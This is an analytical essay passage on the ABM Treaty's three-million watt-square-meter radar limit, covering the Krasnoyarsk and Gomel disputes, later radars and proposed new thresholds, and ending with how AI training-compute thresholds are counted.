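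## Disputed radars at Krasnoyarsk and below the limit

Nobody disputed that the radar near Krasnoyarsk was large enough to exceed the power-aperture limit. The Federation of American Scientists, which doubted that the radar was a violation, expected its power-aperture product to be "far in excess" of three million. Agreed Statement F therefore applied, and the radar was legal only if one of the exceptions covered it. It was not at a permitted ABM site or test range, and it was neither on the Soviet periphery nor facing outward. The remaining exceptions depended on the radar's purpose, and the Soviet government relied on the one for tracking objects in space.

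The United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar at the Standing Consultative Commission in the fall of 1983, a few months after American satellites found it. The American and Soviet governments then argued for six years about its purpose.

### Evidence of purpose

American officials set out their case against the Krasnoyarsk radar in detail in August 1988, in instructions for a treaty review in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*. The radar was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across 4,600 kilometers of Soviet territory. It resembled radars that the Soviets themselves had described as early-warning radars, such as the one at Pechora, and it filled a major gap in those radars' coverage.

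The tilt of the antenna was further evidence that the Krasnoyarsk radar was meant to detect missiles rather than track satellites. A phased array works best along its boresight, the direction at right angles to its face, because the face looks narrower from any other direction. If the face leans back 20 degrees from the vertical, its boresight points 20 degrees above the horizon. The face then presents 94 percent of its area to a missile on the horizon, but only 34 percent to a satellite directly overhead. Leaning the face back 50 degrees changes those figures to 64 and 77 percent. The Krasnoyarsk radar's boresight was low, which suits detecting missiles as they come over the horizon. Soviet representatives replied that the "electrical axis" would point in a different direction from the boresight. A phased array can steer its beam upward, but that did not explain why a radar built to track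 satellites would have its face tilted for the horizon.

The Americans also questioned how useful the radar would be for tracking satellites. It could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed, and it would miss the first orbit of satellites launched from Vandenberg, the American base in California. Satellites in medium and high orbits would pass through its field of view only occasionally, and other Soviet radars could track them better.

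The Federation of American Scientists agreed that ordinary satellite tracking was an unlikely purpose. It estimated that the radar could track fewer than 10 percent of the satellites then in orbit, and that the large radars around Moscow already covered those. But it thought early warning was just as unlikely. The Bering Sea, near the areas where American missile submarines might patrol, was about 5,000 kilometers away. Because the earth is curved, a missile at that distance would have to be about 2,600 kilometers high for the radar to detect it. A warhead at a height of 1,000 kilometers would be detectable only within about 3,400 kilometers, and some warheads aimed at eastern Siberia would never come into view. A radar on the Arctic coast or near the Pacific would have given much earlier warning.

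The Federation concluded that the radar was most likely meant to guide weapons against satellites. The Soviet Union was trying to shorten the time its anti-satellite interceptors needed to reach their targets, and the radar would cover the part of space where the faster interceptions would happen. This use would probably have been legal, since Statement F did not specify why a country might track objects in space. The United States had used its own large phased arrays to support an anti-satellite weapon until 1975.

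The argument was careful but wrong about the radar's purpose. According to Podvig, the Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan for new early-warning radars, and hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying it as a space-surveillance radar. The designers had recommended Norilsk or Yakutsk, farther north and east, but the defense ministry overruled them because of the cost. One radar at the inland site could cover an area that might otherwise need two, and the site had a railway and a power supply nearby. The Federation had considered this explanation but rejected it, because the Soviet Union had plenty of experience building in the Arctic and the Federation assumed that Soviet planners would pay for a good location.

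The Soviet claim wasn't entirely false either. Podvig notes that the radar would certainly have tracked satellites, as early-warning radars commonly do when not needed for anything else. Statement F exempted radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space", but had no rule for a radar with two purposes.

### How much it could have helped a missile defense

American officials agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about how dangerous it was. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, described such radars as the foundation of any nationwide defense. Lawrence Gershwin, a CIA official, told Congress that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars, which would then direct the interceptors. He added that this did not mean the Soviet Union intended to build such a system. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported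 written answers in which Robert Gates of the CIA said that analysts differed over how suitable the radar was for missile defense. The radar was a large, fixed target, and nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere might blind it.

The blinding problem came from the radar's low frequency, about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth that of modern radars for guiding interceptors. The low frequency also made tracking less precise, although the huge antenna partly compensated. At a wavelength of 2 meters, an 80-meter antenna has the same beamwidth as a 4-meter antenna at 10 centimeters, which is about the size and wavelength of one face of the Missile Site Radar. With the signal-to-noise ratio of 20 from the earlier examples, a single measurement at a range of 2,000 kilometers would have a sideways error of about 5.6 kilometers. That is too coarse to guide a short-range interceptor but good enough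 to point another radar at the target.

Members of a congressional delegation that visited the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987 found that the building had windows on most floors and depended on outside electricity, both strange choices if it was meant to operate through a nuclear war. This was good evidence that the radar was not designed to manage a missile defense, but its location was still illegal under the treaty.

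### Six years of explanations

In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop construction at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up its new early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The United States was replacing older radars at both sites with large phased arrays, and neither site was on the periphery of American territory. American officials replied that Article VI restricted only future deployments and that the treaty protected the existing sites as well as the equipment there in 1972. They therefore did not count replacing a radar as a "deployment". The Soviet Union also objected to the power of the new radars. The American instructions called that concern irrelevant because legitimate early-warning radars could exceed three million watt-square metres.

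This reading suited Washington but was open to challenge, because the phased arrays themselves were new. The Federation of American Scientists also doubted the legality of two early-warning radars in Georgia and Texas, whose 240-degree field of view covered large parts of the United States. The United States answered that the treaty required a radar to face outward but did not limit its coverage. In these disputes, too, the governments were arguing about words such as "deploy" and "outward", so a better estimate of power or area would not have settled them.

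Soviet officials knew their case was weak. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note of 24 December 1986, since published by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty's rule on early-warning radars. He explained that it did so because its antenna faced the interior to cover a missile threat from the northeast. He also wrote that the Americans had received "numerous explanations" about the control of space and did not accept them.

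The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to construction in October 1987. The United States considered this insufficient, since work could resume at any time. According to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 312*, even a complete freeze would neither correct the violation nor remove its military effect. American negotiators wanted the Soviet Union to demolish the transmitter and receiver buildings and blow up their foundations. If the buildings remained, the Soviet Union would keep most of the head start the treaty was meant to deny it.

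In July 1988 Soviet negotiators offered to remove the radar's equipment but keep its buildings, and only if the United States accepted a strict reading of the treaty's limits on testing new missile defenses. The treaty review that August ended without agreement. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the United States declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" as long as the radar stood and threatened to call it a "material breach", which could have given the United States legal grounds for leaving the treaty. Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, noted in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell) to President* (1988) that Reagan had decided not to declare a material breach during the review.

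The Soviet Union next proposed turning the site into an international center for space research. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting in which Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, presented the idea to American officials. In September 1989 he agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. American officials reported in February 1990 that dismantling had not begun, though there were signs of preparation. Podvig lists the radar as dismantled after 1989.

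The violation gained the Soviet Union very little. Podvig judges that the gap in its warning coverage was not serious, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were submarine-launched and too inaccurate for a disarming first strike. Meanwhile, the radar gave the Reagan administration an argument for the Strategic Defense Initiative, its program to develop a nationwide missile defense. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that Shevardnadze's admission removed that argument.

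Russia built an early-warning radar in the same area after the treaty had ended. This radar, of a newer and smaller type, went on duty at Yeniseysk in December 2017, and *Early warning*, an online guide to the Russian system, lists it as operational in 2026.

### What the limit contributed

Analysts could tell from photographs of the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar that it exceeded the three-million limit and so needed an exemption. The dispute over whether it qualified for one lasted six years, until the Soviet Union admitted that it did not. Even complete Soviet engineering data might not have settled the dispute sooner. In the 1988 instructions, the United States rejected a Soviet proposal to classify radars by their technical characteristics, because American officials expected such comparisons to give "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for missile defense or early warning.

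Yet the limit made the Soviet position much harder to defend. Without it, the Soviet Union could have called the radar an air-traffic or research radar, or a general military radar with a secret function, and Article VI would not have prohibited any of these inland. Statement F left only a few acceptable explanations, and each had consequences that outsiders could check. A satellite-tracking radar should be able to see a useful number of satellites, and this one could not. The Soviet government did not have to prove its claim, but it had to keep repeating it even though its own officials knew it was false.

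This pressure worked slowly and depended on politics. Both houses of Congress demanded the radar's removal almost unanimously, and American negotiators made it a condition for further agreements. But the Soviet Union resisted similar demands for years before Gorbachev's government began to admit past mistakes. A Soviet government less interested in new agreements might have finished the radar and continued to call it a satellite tracker.

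### Flat Twin and Pawn Shop

The Krasnoyarsk radar exceeded the limit, so it at least clearly needed explaining. Small radars fell below the limit, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union began testing two that worried American officials because they could be moved. Flat Twin, first observed in 1971, tracked targets and guided interceptors. It was modular, and Military Periscope's *Flat Twin radar* reports that crews could take it apart, move it and reassemble it at a prepared site in six to eight weeks. Pawn Shop, a smaller companion radar, fitted into a container the size of a van.

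The American charges against Pawn Shop and Flat Twin did not give a power-aperture product for either radar. Pawn Shop was probably below the limit of three million, because an antenna small enough to fit in its container would have needed hundreds of kilowatts of mean power to reach that limit. Flat Twin was larger, and it is unclear whether it exceeded the limit. The Federation of American Scientists thought the rapidly deployable Soviet radars were much larger than the radar of the American Patriot air-defense system.

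The Soviet Union had tested both types of radar in an ABM mode, so they counted as ABM radars whatever their power-aperture product and could be located only at permitted sites and test ranges. The more serious problem was how fast a country could deploy them, since their modular design removed part of the long construction time on which the treaty relied.

In 1975 the Soviet Union moved a Flat Twin radar from its test range at Sary Shagan to the Kamchatka peninsula within months. The treaty banned mobile ABM radars, but American negotiators had said in 1972 that "mobile" meant designed to be moved frequently in service. Flat Twin hardly met that description, and a 1978 American government report concluded that the new system was not mobile in this sense. It estimated that one complete site would take about half a year to build and a nationwide system several years.

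### The parts at Gomel

In early 1987, Soviet crews dismantled some of these radars at Sary Shagan. Later that year, parts of a Flat Twin and an empty Pawn Shop container turned up at an electronics plant in Gomel, in Soviet Belarus. The Soviet Union said it would use the parts in the civilian economy. The United States accused it of deploying ABM radars where the treaty did not allow them.

American inspectors visited at Soviet invitation in December 1987 and reportedly found the radars in pieces. The United States did not change its position. In the 1988 instructions, it argued that workers had built a base for the Flat Twin's pedestal, and that this was "initiation of deployment" whether or not the radar could operate. The Soviet Union continued to deny a violation but offered in October 1988 to destroy the remaining parts, and did so that winter.

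The American charge was weak. Sidney Graybeal, a former American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission, compared the move to sending a test radar back to its manufacturer and taking it apart there. A pedestal base is some evidence that the Soviets intended to reassemble the radar, perhaps for work at the plant, but one incomplete radar could not have defended Gomel. Still, the rule on types of radar had a practical advantage over the exception for space tracking. Once both sides knew that a Flat Twin was an ABM radar, they could resolve the dispute by destroying identifiable equipment, without agreeing on why it was there.

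### Many small radars in place of a few large ones

The larger worry was that the Soviet Union might build many such radars. Small radars can replace a large one in two ways, which differ greatly in cost.

Several small radars can divide the sky between them. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, a radar with a product of 300 million can search one steradian for warheads out to 2,040 kilometers. A hundred radars of three million each could do the same if each searched a hundredth of that area. Statement F would allow all of them, but together they would need as much power and antenna area as the large radar, so a country would save nothing by evading the limit this way. A hundred large antennas in one place would also be hard to overlook.

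The cheaper method is to search with permitted early-warning radars and use their data to aim another radar. If the data narrowed its search to a hundredth of a steradian, even a radar at a tenth of the limit could detect the warhead at about 1,150 kilometers instead of 363. At that distance the search area would be roughly 115 kilometers across, so an error of a few kilometers in the data would hardly matter.

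American officials feared something similar, with the Pechora-type radars finding targets for Flat Twins and Pawn Shops spread around the country. *Response to Senator Helms' Soviet ABM Compliance Questions* (Staples 1987), circulated that August, contained a draft answer to Helms, who had asked whether the Soviet Union was already mass-producing these radars in secret. According to the draft, there was no evidence of this, and the chance of a widespread Soviet deployment in the late 1980s or early 1990s was roughly 10 percent. A new ABM radar facility would take at least three to five years to build and bring into operation, and a nationwide system would require much more construction.

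The Federation of American Scientists had argued in 1984 that a country preparing such a defense would be doing many other things that outsiders could see, including building more radars suited to guiding interceptors. It added that Soviet technology resembled American systems of a decade earlier, which the United States had judged of little use against a large attack. Other critics of the charge noted that the network would depend on a handful of early-warning radars that an attacker could destroy first. In 1988 a Defense Department spokesman said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had tested those radars together with Flat Twin or Pawn Shop.

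These were good reasons to doubt that the Soviet Union was building a nationwide defense, but they were weaker support for the three-million limit, because they relied on the vulnerability of Soviet radars, the state of Soviet technology and the absence of tests. A country with better equipment could have designed new small radars for air defense, kept each below the limit and never tested them against missiles.

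In June 1985 American negotiators told the Soviet side that a country could not violate Article I, the general ban on a "base" for a nationwide defense, without also violating a later provision of the treaty. On that reading, a country that accused another of violating Article I with small radars would have had to show that the radars also broke another rule, most likely Article VI's ban on giving non-ABM radars the ability to counter strategic missiles. That ban had no numerical threshold either.

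The Soviet Union did not test the treaty this way with its Flat Twin and Pawn Shop radars. American intelligence observed only three of each, none of them part of Moscow's defense. By 1990, only two of the Flat Twins and none of the Pawn Shops remained.

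## How the fixed number aged and the attempts to write new thresholds

The limit of three million watt-square-meters stayed the same from 1972 until the treaty ended in 2002. In that time, engineers built radars that were well below the limit but still useful for missile defense. They also developed infrared telescopes that could perform some of a large radar's tasks but had a power-aperture product of zero, because they emit nothing. American and Soviet scientists proposed new numerical limits for such equipment in the 1980s, and diplomats signed a different set in 1997, but neither set took effect.

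### More power at shorter wavelengths

The power-aperture product was a reasonable proxy in 1972 partly because designers could not get much power at short wavelengths. Solid-state transmitters changed that. A solid-state radar combines the output of small transistor amplifiers, one behind each antenna element, instead of feeding the antenna from a few large vacuum tubes.

PAVE PAWS, an American early-warning radar, used 1,792 of these modules on each face at a wavelength of about 70 centimeters. By the 1990s Raytheon was making modules for the X band, at wavelengths of around 3 centimeters. The radar for Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) used them. THAAD was a US Army system for defending against missiles with shorter ranges than the strategic missiles the treaty covered.

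The production version of that radar, the AN/TPY-2, has 25,344 modules on an antenna of 9.2 square meters. There is no official figure for its power, but in an article on X-band radars, Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) estimates that each module radiates 16 watts during a pulse and transmits a fifth of the time. That gives an average of 3.2 watts per module and about 81 kilowatts for the whole antenna. Multiplying this power by the antenna's area gives about 0.75 million watt-square meters, a quarter of the limit. But in the tracking equation, a shorter wavelength also improves performance. By that measure, the AN/TPY-2 is at least twice as capable as a Missile Site Radar with the power-aperture product of three million that the treaty assigned to it.

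Two earlier THAAD radars, delivered in 1996, had the same antenna area and the same number of modules. Their modules averaged only about 1.2 watts, so their power-aperture product was about 0.28 million. More powerful modules later raised the product by a factor of 2.7, but the antenna stayed the same size, so an analyst with only satellite photographs would have had no reason to revise the estimate.

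Solid-state radars were also quicker to make. In 1994 Raytheon expected its output to peak at about 5,900 modules a month, enough for one full antenna in a little over four months. A radar needs much more than modules, but the THAAD radar was transportable and did not need a building like the MSR's. That building took years to construct, a delay the treaty's drafters had counted on.

Signal processing improved as well. The SPY-1, the radar on the US Navy's Aegis ships, was originally built for air defense. Its antenna faces are about the same size as the MSR's, roughly 12 square meters, and it works at a similar wavelength. A later missile-defense version of Aegis added a signal processor that could form images of objects in flight. According to Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), an article on the SPY-1, the radar could then probably distinguish features half a meter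 to one meter apart in range. That is five to ten times as fine as Nike-X's best pulses would have allowed, but it does not increase the power-aperture product.

### The products of four later radars

The table gives the power-aperture products of four American radars, with the MSR's agreed value for comparison. The search ranges are for a radar that, as in the earlier worked example, searches one steradian every ten seconds for a warhead with a radar cross section of 0.1 square meters.

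| Radar | Mean power × antenna area | Product | Share of the limit | Search range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis SPY-1D | 40 kW × 12 m² | 0.49 million | 0.16 | 410 km |
| AN/TPY-2 (THAAD) | 81 kW × 9.2 m² | 0.75 million | 0.25 | 455 km |
| Missile Site Radar | Set by treaty | 3 million | 1 | 645 km |
| PAVE PAWS, one face | 145.6 kW × 384 m² | 56 million | 19 | 1,340 km |
| BMEWS, one face | 255 kW × 515 m² | 131 million | 44 | 1,660 km |

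The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, gave the Aegis radar's power-aperture product as 485 kilowatt-square-meters in 2004. The mean power is that figure divided by the antenna area. Mostly Missile Defense's *Space Surveillance Sensors* (2012) gives diameters of 22.1 and 25.6 meters for the two largest radars, and their areas are calculated by treating each face as a circle.

PAVE PAWS also shows how much it could matter that the treaty did not define "mean emitted power". One face can transmit for up to 25 percent of the time, but it normally transmits for 18 percent, and for as little as 11 percent when the other face needs more. Its power-aperture product is 56 million at the maximum, 40 million in normal use and 25 million at the minimum. All three are far above the limit of three million, so the choice among them does not change the legal answer, though it might have for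 a radar near the limit.

The two radars below the limit both guide interceptors. By the end of 2012 the Navy was due to have 24 destroyers and five cruisers with Aegis upgrades for missile defense. The Aegis radar, the SPY-1, is not a powerful search radar by the standards of the 1970s. The only public figure for its tracking range against a specific target is more than 165 kilometers for an object the size of a golf ball, which implies at least 310 kilometers for a typical warhead. The AN/TPY-2 can guide THAAD interceptors, or it can be placed near an enemy's launch sites to send early tracking data to other parts of a defense.

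The radars above the limit were for early warning, which Agreed Statement F exempted. The Soviet Union had objected to the radars at Thule and Fylingdales, which are part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). These two radars and the PAVE PAWS radar at Beale Air Force Base in California later became part of the American national missile defense. The changes at Beale apparently involved no new hardware, so a radar that had only given warning of an attack began to support interceptors without any change in its power or antenna area.

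Cobra Dane, a large phased array in Alaska, changed in a similar way but started under a different exemption. The United States first developed it to collect intelligence to check Soviet compliance with the SALT II treaty on offensive weapons, and it now has a missile-defense mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cobra Dane*. Its shorter wavelength lets it classify objects more accurately than PAVE PAWS and BMEWS can, according to *Cobra Dane* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

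### Help from infrared sensors

The AN/TPY-2's range in the worked example rises from 455 to about 1,440 kilometers if outside information narrows its search to a hundredth of a steradian. In 1972 that information would most likely have come from a large early-warning radar. By the 1980s, engineers in the Strategic Defense Initiative were designing satellite and airborne infrared sensors that could supply it.

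The most advanced of these was the Airborne Optical System, an infrared telescope in a modified Boeing 767. It was to track warheads above the atmosphere and identify them for interceptors, much as the PAR had done for Safeguard. The treaty banned developing, testing or deploying airborne ABM components, so the system's legality depended on whether it counted as a "component".

The Reagan administration argued that the aircraft was an "adjunct", not an ABM component, because it could not stay in the air long enough, had limited data processing, and could not replace an ABM radar by itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Clarifying ABM Treaty Ambiguities* (1987) answered that fewer than forty such aircraft could keep up a continuous watch, and that satellites could not check the software inside one. It also pointed out that Nike-Zeus had used four kinds of radar, none of which could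 do the whole job. By the administration's reasoning, all four would have been adjuncts and the system would have had no radar components.

The objection is strong, but the Federation conceded that neither the treaty's text nor the public negotiating record clearly settled the matter. The treaty contained "a precise threshold definition" for radars but none for telescopes and lasers.

### The proposed thresholds

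The Federation wanted to fill the gap with numerical limits. Two governments could probably agree on whether a mirror was more than two meters across, even if they never agreed on what "development" or "component" meant. John Pike, the Federation's associate director for space policy, worked out a set of these limits in a 200-page study.

- **Lasers:** a brightness of no more than 10¹⁹ watts per steradian, or the same number of joules per steradian for pulsed lasers.
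- **Interceptors:** no tests above an altitude of 40 kilometers in which an interceptor came within 10 kilometers of its target at more than 10 meters per second. Below that altitude, tests at more than 4 kilometers per second would fall under the treaty's ABM rules.
- **Mirrors and aircraft windows:** an area of no more than 5 square meters.
- **Reactors in orbit:** no more than 5 kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, with exceptions for scientific spacecraft.
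- **Large radars:** a cap on the number of transmitting faces, perhaps fifteen for each country, and a maximum distance from the border, perhaps 350 kilometers. The three-million figure would fall to 300,000.
- **Launches:** no more than 300 tons of payload into orbit each year.

The proposed limit on laser brightness is the closest counterpart to the radar limit. Brightness measures how much power a laser concentrates into a given angle. For an ideal beam, it is roughly the power times the mirror area divided by the square of the wavelength. A one-megawatt laser with a wavelength of one micrometer and a 5-square-meter mirror has a brightness of 5 × 10¹⁸, half the proposed limit. At ten megawatts, its brightness would be five times the limit. Because brightness includes the wavelength, which the radar product leaves out, it would have tracked a laser's usefulness as a weapon more closely.

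The Federation chose its laser limit by estimating how long it would delay a useful weapon. American military lasers had become about a hundred times brighter every five years since the early 1970s, and an effective defense would need lasers hundreds or thousands of times brighter than the limit. At that pace, a country would need roughly five to eight years to close the gap. The Pentagon's 1971 paper had contained no such calculation for radars. But the Federation also put the minimum brightness for any ABM use at about 10¹⁶, a thousandth of its limit, so lasers with some value against missiles would have remained legal.

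The mirror limit was not fully settled. A round mirror two meters across has an area of 3.1 square meters, while one with an area of 5 square meters is about 2.5 meters across. According to the Federation, the first version of the Airborne Optical System would have passed the 5-square-meter test, but a later version with a laser rangefinder would not have.

The Federation thought the power-aperture product reflected radar performance "very well" and wanted only to lower the limit, mainly out of concern about defenses against shorter-range missiles. A limit of 300,000 would have ruled out the later SPY-1D and the production AN/TPY-2 on land or at sea, unless they were exempted. The original Aegis radar, the SPY-1A, would have been borderline. Its transmitter averaged 32 kilowatts, which gives a product of 384,000 with a 12-square-meter antenna, but the product was only about 270,000 if the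 radar lost as much power between transmitter and antenna as the later version apparently does.

### Soviet interest and American refusal

The idea of thresholds first came up in early 1984, at a meeting between the Federation and Soviet scientists. Private talks continued. In February 1987, technical experts from both countries discussed the subject for three days at a forum in Moscow and endorsed the approach in a joint communiqué.

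The official Soviet position was moving the same way. Until early 1985 Moscow wanted to ban even research on space weapons. It then proposed confining the work to laboratories, and press reports before the Geneva summit that year suggested it would accept ceilings on the power of lasers tested in space. Roald Sagdeev, a leading Soviet space scientist, said in October 1986 that tests with "modest instruments" could be permissible. In April 1987 Gorbachev suggested that experts from the two countries agree on a list of devices that neither would put into space.

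Some American officials were interested too. Paul Nitze, by then a senior arms control adviser, said publicly that he would like an agreement of this kind. In January 1987 the two governments set up a working group in Geneva to discuss what the treaty permitted. But the American members had instructions only to repeat their government's reading of it, and a presidential directive barred them from discussing the treaty's limits on testing in detail.

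Under the broad interpretation, announced in 1985, the treaty did not restrict the development or testing of technologies that were new since 1972. Holmes and Weinrod (1987) defended this reading in *Weighing the Evidence*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. They relied on Agreed Statement D, in which the two sides agreed to discuss limits on any future ABM systems "based on other physical principles". They asked why the negotiators had written a separate statement about such systems if the treaty's articles already covered them.

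Their practical argument explains the refusal better. Under the narrower reading, a sensor in space could observe targets in orbit but could not track a missile for an interceptor, and experimenters would have to keep particle beams at low power. Holmes and Weinrod thought that nobody could judge from such tests whether a defense would work. A threshold would have made many of the same restrictions permanent. An administration that believed it could test at any power had no reason to negotiate a limit.

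### The case for and against numbers

The Federation's best argument was that the two governments were already using thresholds. An official deciding whether a telescope had "ABM capabilities" had to have some level of performance in mind, and each government chose that level for itself. Writing the number down would at least have made it the same for both, and engineers would have known in advance which experiments were legal.

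But a numerical limit can become outdated as technology changes. The Federation itself noted that ten or twenty years earlier, an interceptor's size had been a fair guide to its ability, but small homing sensors had since made it possible to build interceptors smaller than an anti-aircraft rocket. A limit on volume written in 1972 would not have covered them. A limit on mirror area had a similar weakness, because a telescope's performance also depends on its detectors and computers.

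Checking the limits would have been harder than measuring a radar face from orbit. Observatories cover their mirrors when not in use, so the two sides would have had to agree to open the domes from time to time. Measuring laser brightness would probably have required monitoring stations inside the other country, a few kilometers from each laser, to record light that the air scattered out of the beam. The Federation also saw a danger in relying on satellites, because a large infrared telescope built to verify the treaty might be hard to distinguish from one built for missile defense.

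These objections were better reasons to review the numbers regularly than to have none. The Federation expected new technologies to need new limits, and it wanted the Standing Consultative Commission to add them.

### The line between theater and strategic defense

The next attempt to set a threshold arose from theater missile defense. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia, and one killed 28 American service members. The US government then gave priority to theater defenses such as THAAD, which protect troops and allies in a region from shorter-range missiles. The treaty did not limit such defenses, but it banned giving them the ability to counter strategic missiles, without defining "strategic".

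The 1972 offensive arms agreement had covered an old Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers. If that missile counted as strategic, a defense against China's CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 kilometers, might count as an ABM system. This possible definition of "strategic" was awkward for the United States, so in late 1993 the Clinton administration opened talks on a dividing line between ABM systems and other missile defenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

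The United States proposed that an interceptor count as an ABM interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. The CSS-2 reaches about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reach at least 7. Russia wanted to limit what a system could do, whether or not its owner had tested that capability. It proposed a maximum interceptor speed of 3 kilometers per second and restrictions on the number and location of theater defenses and the power of their radars.

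The two countries had reversed positions since 1972, when the Americans pressed for a ban on giving anti-aircraft systems an ABM capability and the Soviets called the danger hypothetical. *Twixt Scilla and Charybdis* (Faggioli 1996), a US Army War College paper that defended the Clinton proposal, reports one Soviet negotiator's remark that an automatic rifle might occasionally bring down an airplane without being an air-defense weapon.

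After nearly four years of talks, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements in New York on 26 September 1997. The texts, in the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*, divide theater defenses by the speed of their interceptors. A system complied with the treaty if its interceptor never exceeded 3 kilometers per second in tests and the target missile never exceeded 5 kilometers per second or a range of 3,500 kilometers. The same target limits applied to tests of faster interceptors, which could not be based in space. Each government would decide for itself whether systems with these faster interceptors complied with the treaty.

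Interceptor speed mattered because it determines how much territory one battery can defend. In 100 seconds, a missile averaging 3 kilometers per second can travel 300 kilometers, and one averaging 4.5 can travel 450, so it can cover more than twice the area. The speed limit also suited existing programs. THAAD's interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometers per second, just under the limit, while the Navy was considering designs that reached 4 to 4.8.

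### Why the new line ignored radar power

The 1997 statements applied to radars only through the tests in which they took part. They set no limit on power or antenna area, so the Russian proposal to restrict radar power had failed. Agreed Statement F still applied, but it hardly affected theater defenses. Faggioli noted that the THAAD radar was "within the Treaty limit for non-ABM radars", and even the later production version could have quadrupled its power-aperture product before reaching the limit of three million.

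A lower limit would have affected the THAAD radars of 1996 only if it was below about 0.28 million, and the United States had entered the talks to protect that program. Power was also a poor way to separate theater defenses from strategic ones. The echo from a warhead depends much more on its size, shape and material than on its speed, so a radar that can track a theater missile's warhead at 500 kilometers can track a similar strategic warhead at about the same distance. The strategic warhead is faster, however, and leaves the defense less time. A warhead covers 1,000 kilometers in 200 seconds at 5 kilometers per second, and in 143 seconds at 7.

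Speed was also easier to check. American officials had doubted since the 1970s that they could accurately measure the power of enough Soviet radars, but each country could track the other's missile tests with its own radars. The weakness of a rule based on tests, as Russia had pointed out at the start, was that a defense might work against strategic missiles even if nobody had ever tested it against one.

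The signatories allowed for change. In a joint statement that March, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had observed that theater-defense technology "is in its early stages and continues to evolve". They agreed to exchange detailed information on their plans every year and to take questions to the Standing Consultative Commission. The parties could also have taken up the three-million figure in the commission or in the joint reviews that the treaty required every five years.

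### The end of the limit

The 1997 agreements never came into force. Many Republicans in Congress opposed them, some because they would restrict American theater defenses and others because they would prolong a treaty that kept the United States from defending its own territory. Clinton planned to send them to the Senate once Russia had ratified START II, a treaty on offensive weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia approved both START II and the 1997 agreements, but the Senate did not approve the 1997 agreements.

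The limit of three million watt-square meters lapsed with the rest of the treaty on 13 June 2002. It had never been amended, and no later agreement replaced it. *Improving U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense Policy* (Lewis and von Hippel, 2018) estimates that the United States spent an average of $10 billion a year on missile defense in the years that followed. The United States placed an AN/TPY-2 radar in northern Japan in 2006 and put another X-band radar on a floating platform in the Pacific. The floating radar has a mean power of about 91 kilowatts, so an antenna of 33 square meters would be enough to reach the old limit. Article V of the treaty had banned ABM radars at sea regardless of their power.

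## How AI training-compute thresholds resemble the radar limit

In the 2020s, lawmakers in Europe and the United States began to regulate artificial intelligence with similar numerical thresholds. They wanted stricter rules for the models most able to cause serious harm, but nobody can measure that ability before a model exists. They therefore based the thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication.

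### How to count training compute

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its parameters. Training adjusts them step by step so that the model gets better at predicting text, which the developer divides into tokens (words or pieces of words). In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each parameter costs about two operations per token for the prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more for working out how to adjust it. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the total is roughly

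C = 6 × N × D

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N is the number used per token.

Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. The newer H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion. Real training runs fall well short of top speed. At 40 percent of it, 10,000 H100s would finish the 200-billion-parameter model in about 35 days. A regulator can compare two independent figures, because the developer knows the parameters and tokens and the data center's owner knows the chips and hours.

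Lawmakers also have to decide which operations to count. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text first (pre-training) and then improve it with smaller, more specialized rounds of training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because later rounds typically added about 1 percent to the total and rarely more than 14 percent, and because many companies may modify the same model and each would have to count again. Developers have since put much more computation into the later rounds, which weakens the first reason. The choice can change a model's legal status. If pre-training took 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations and later training added 10 percent, the model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵ only if later training counts.

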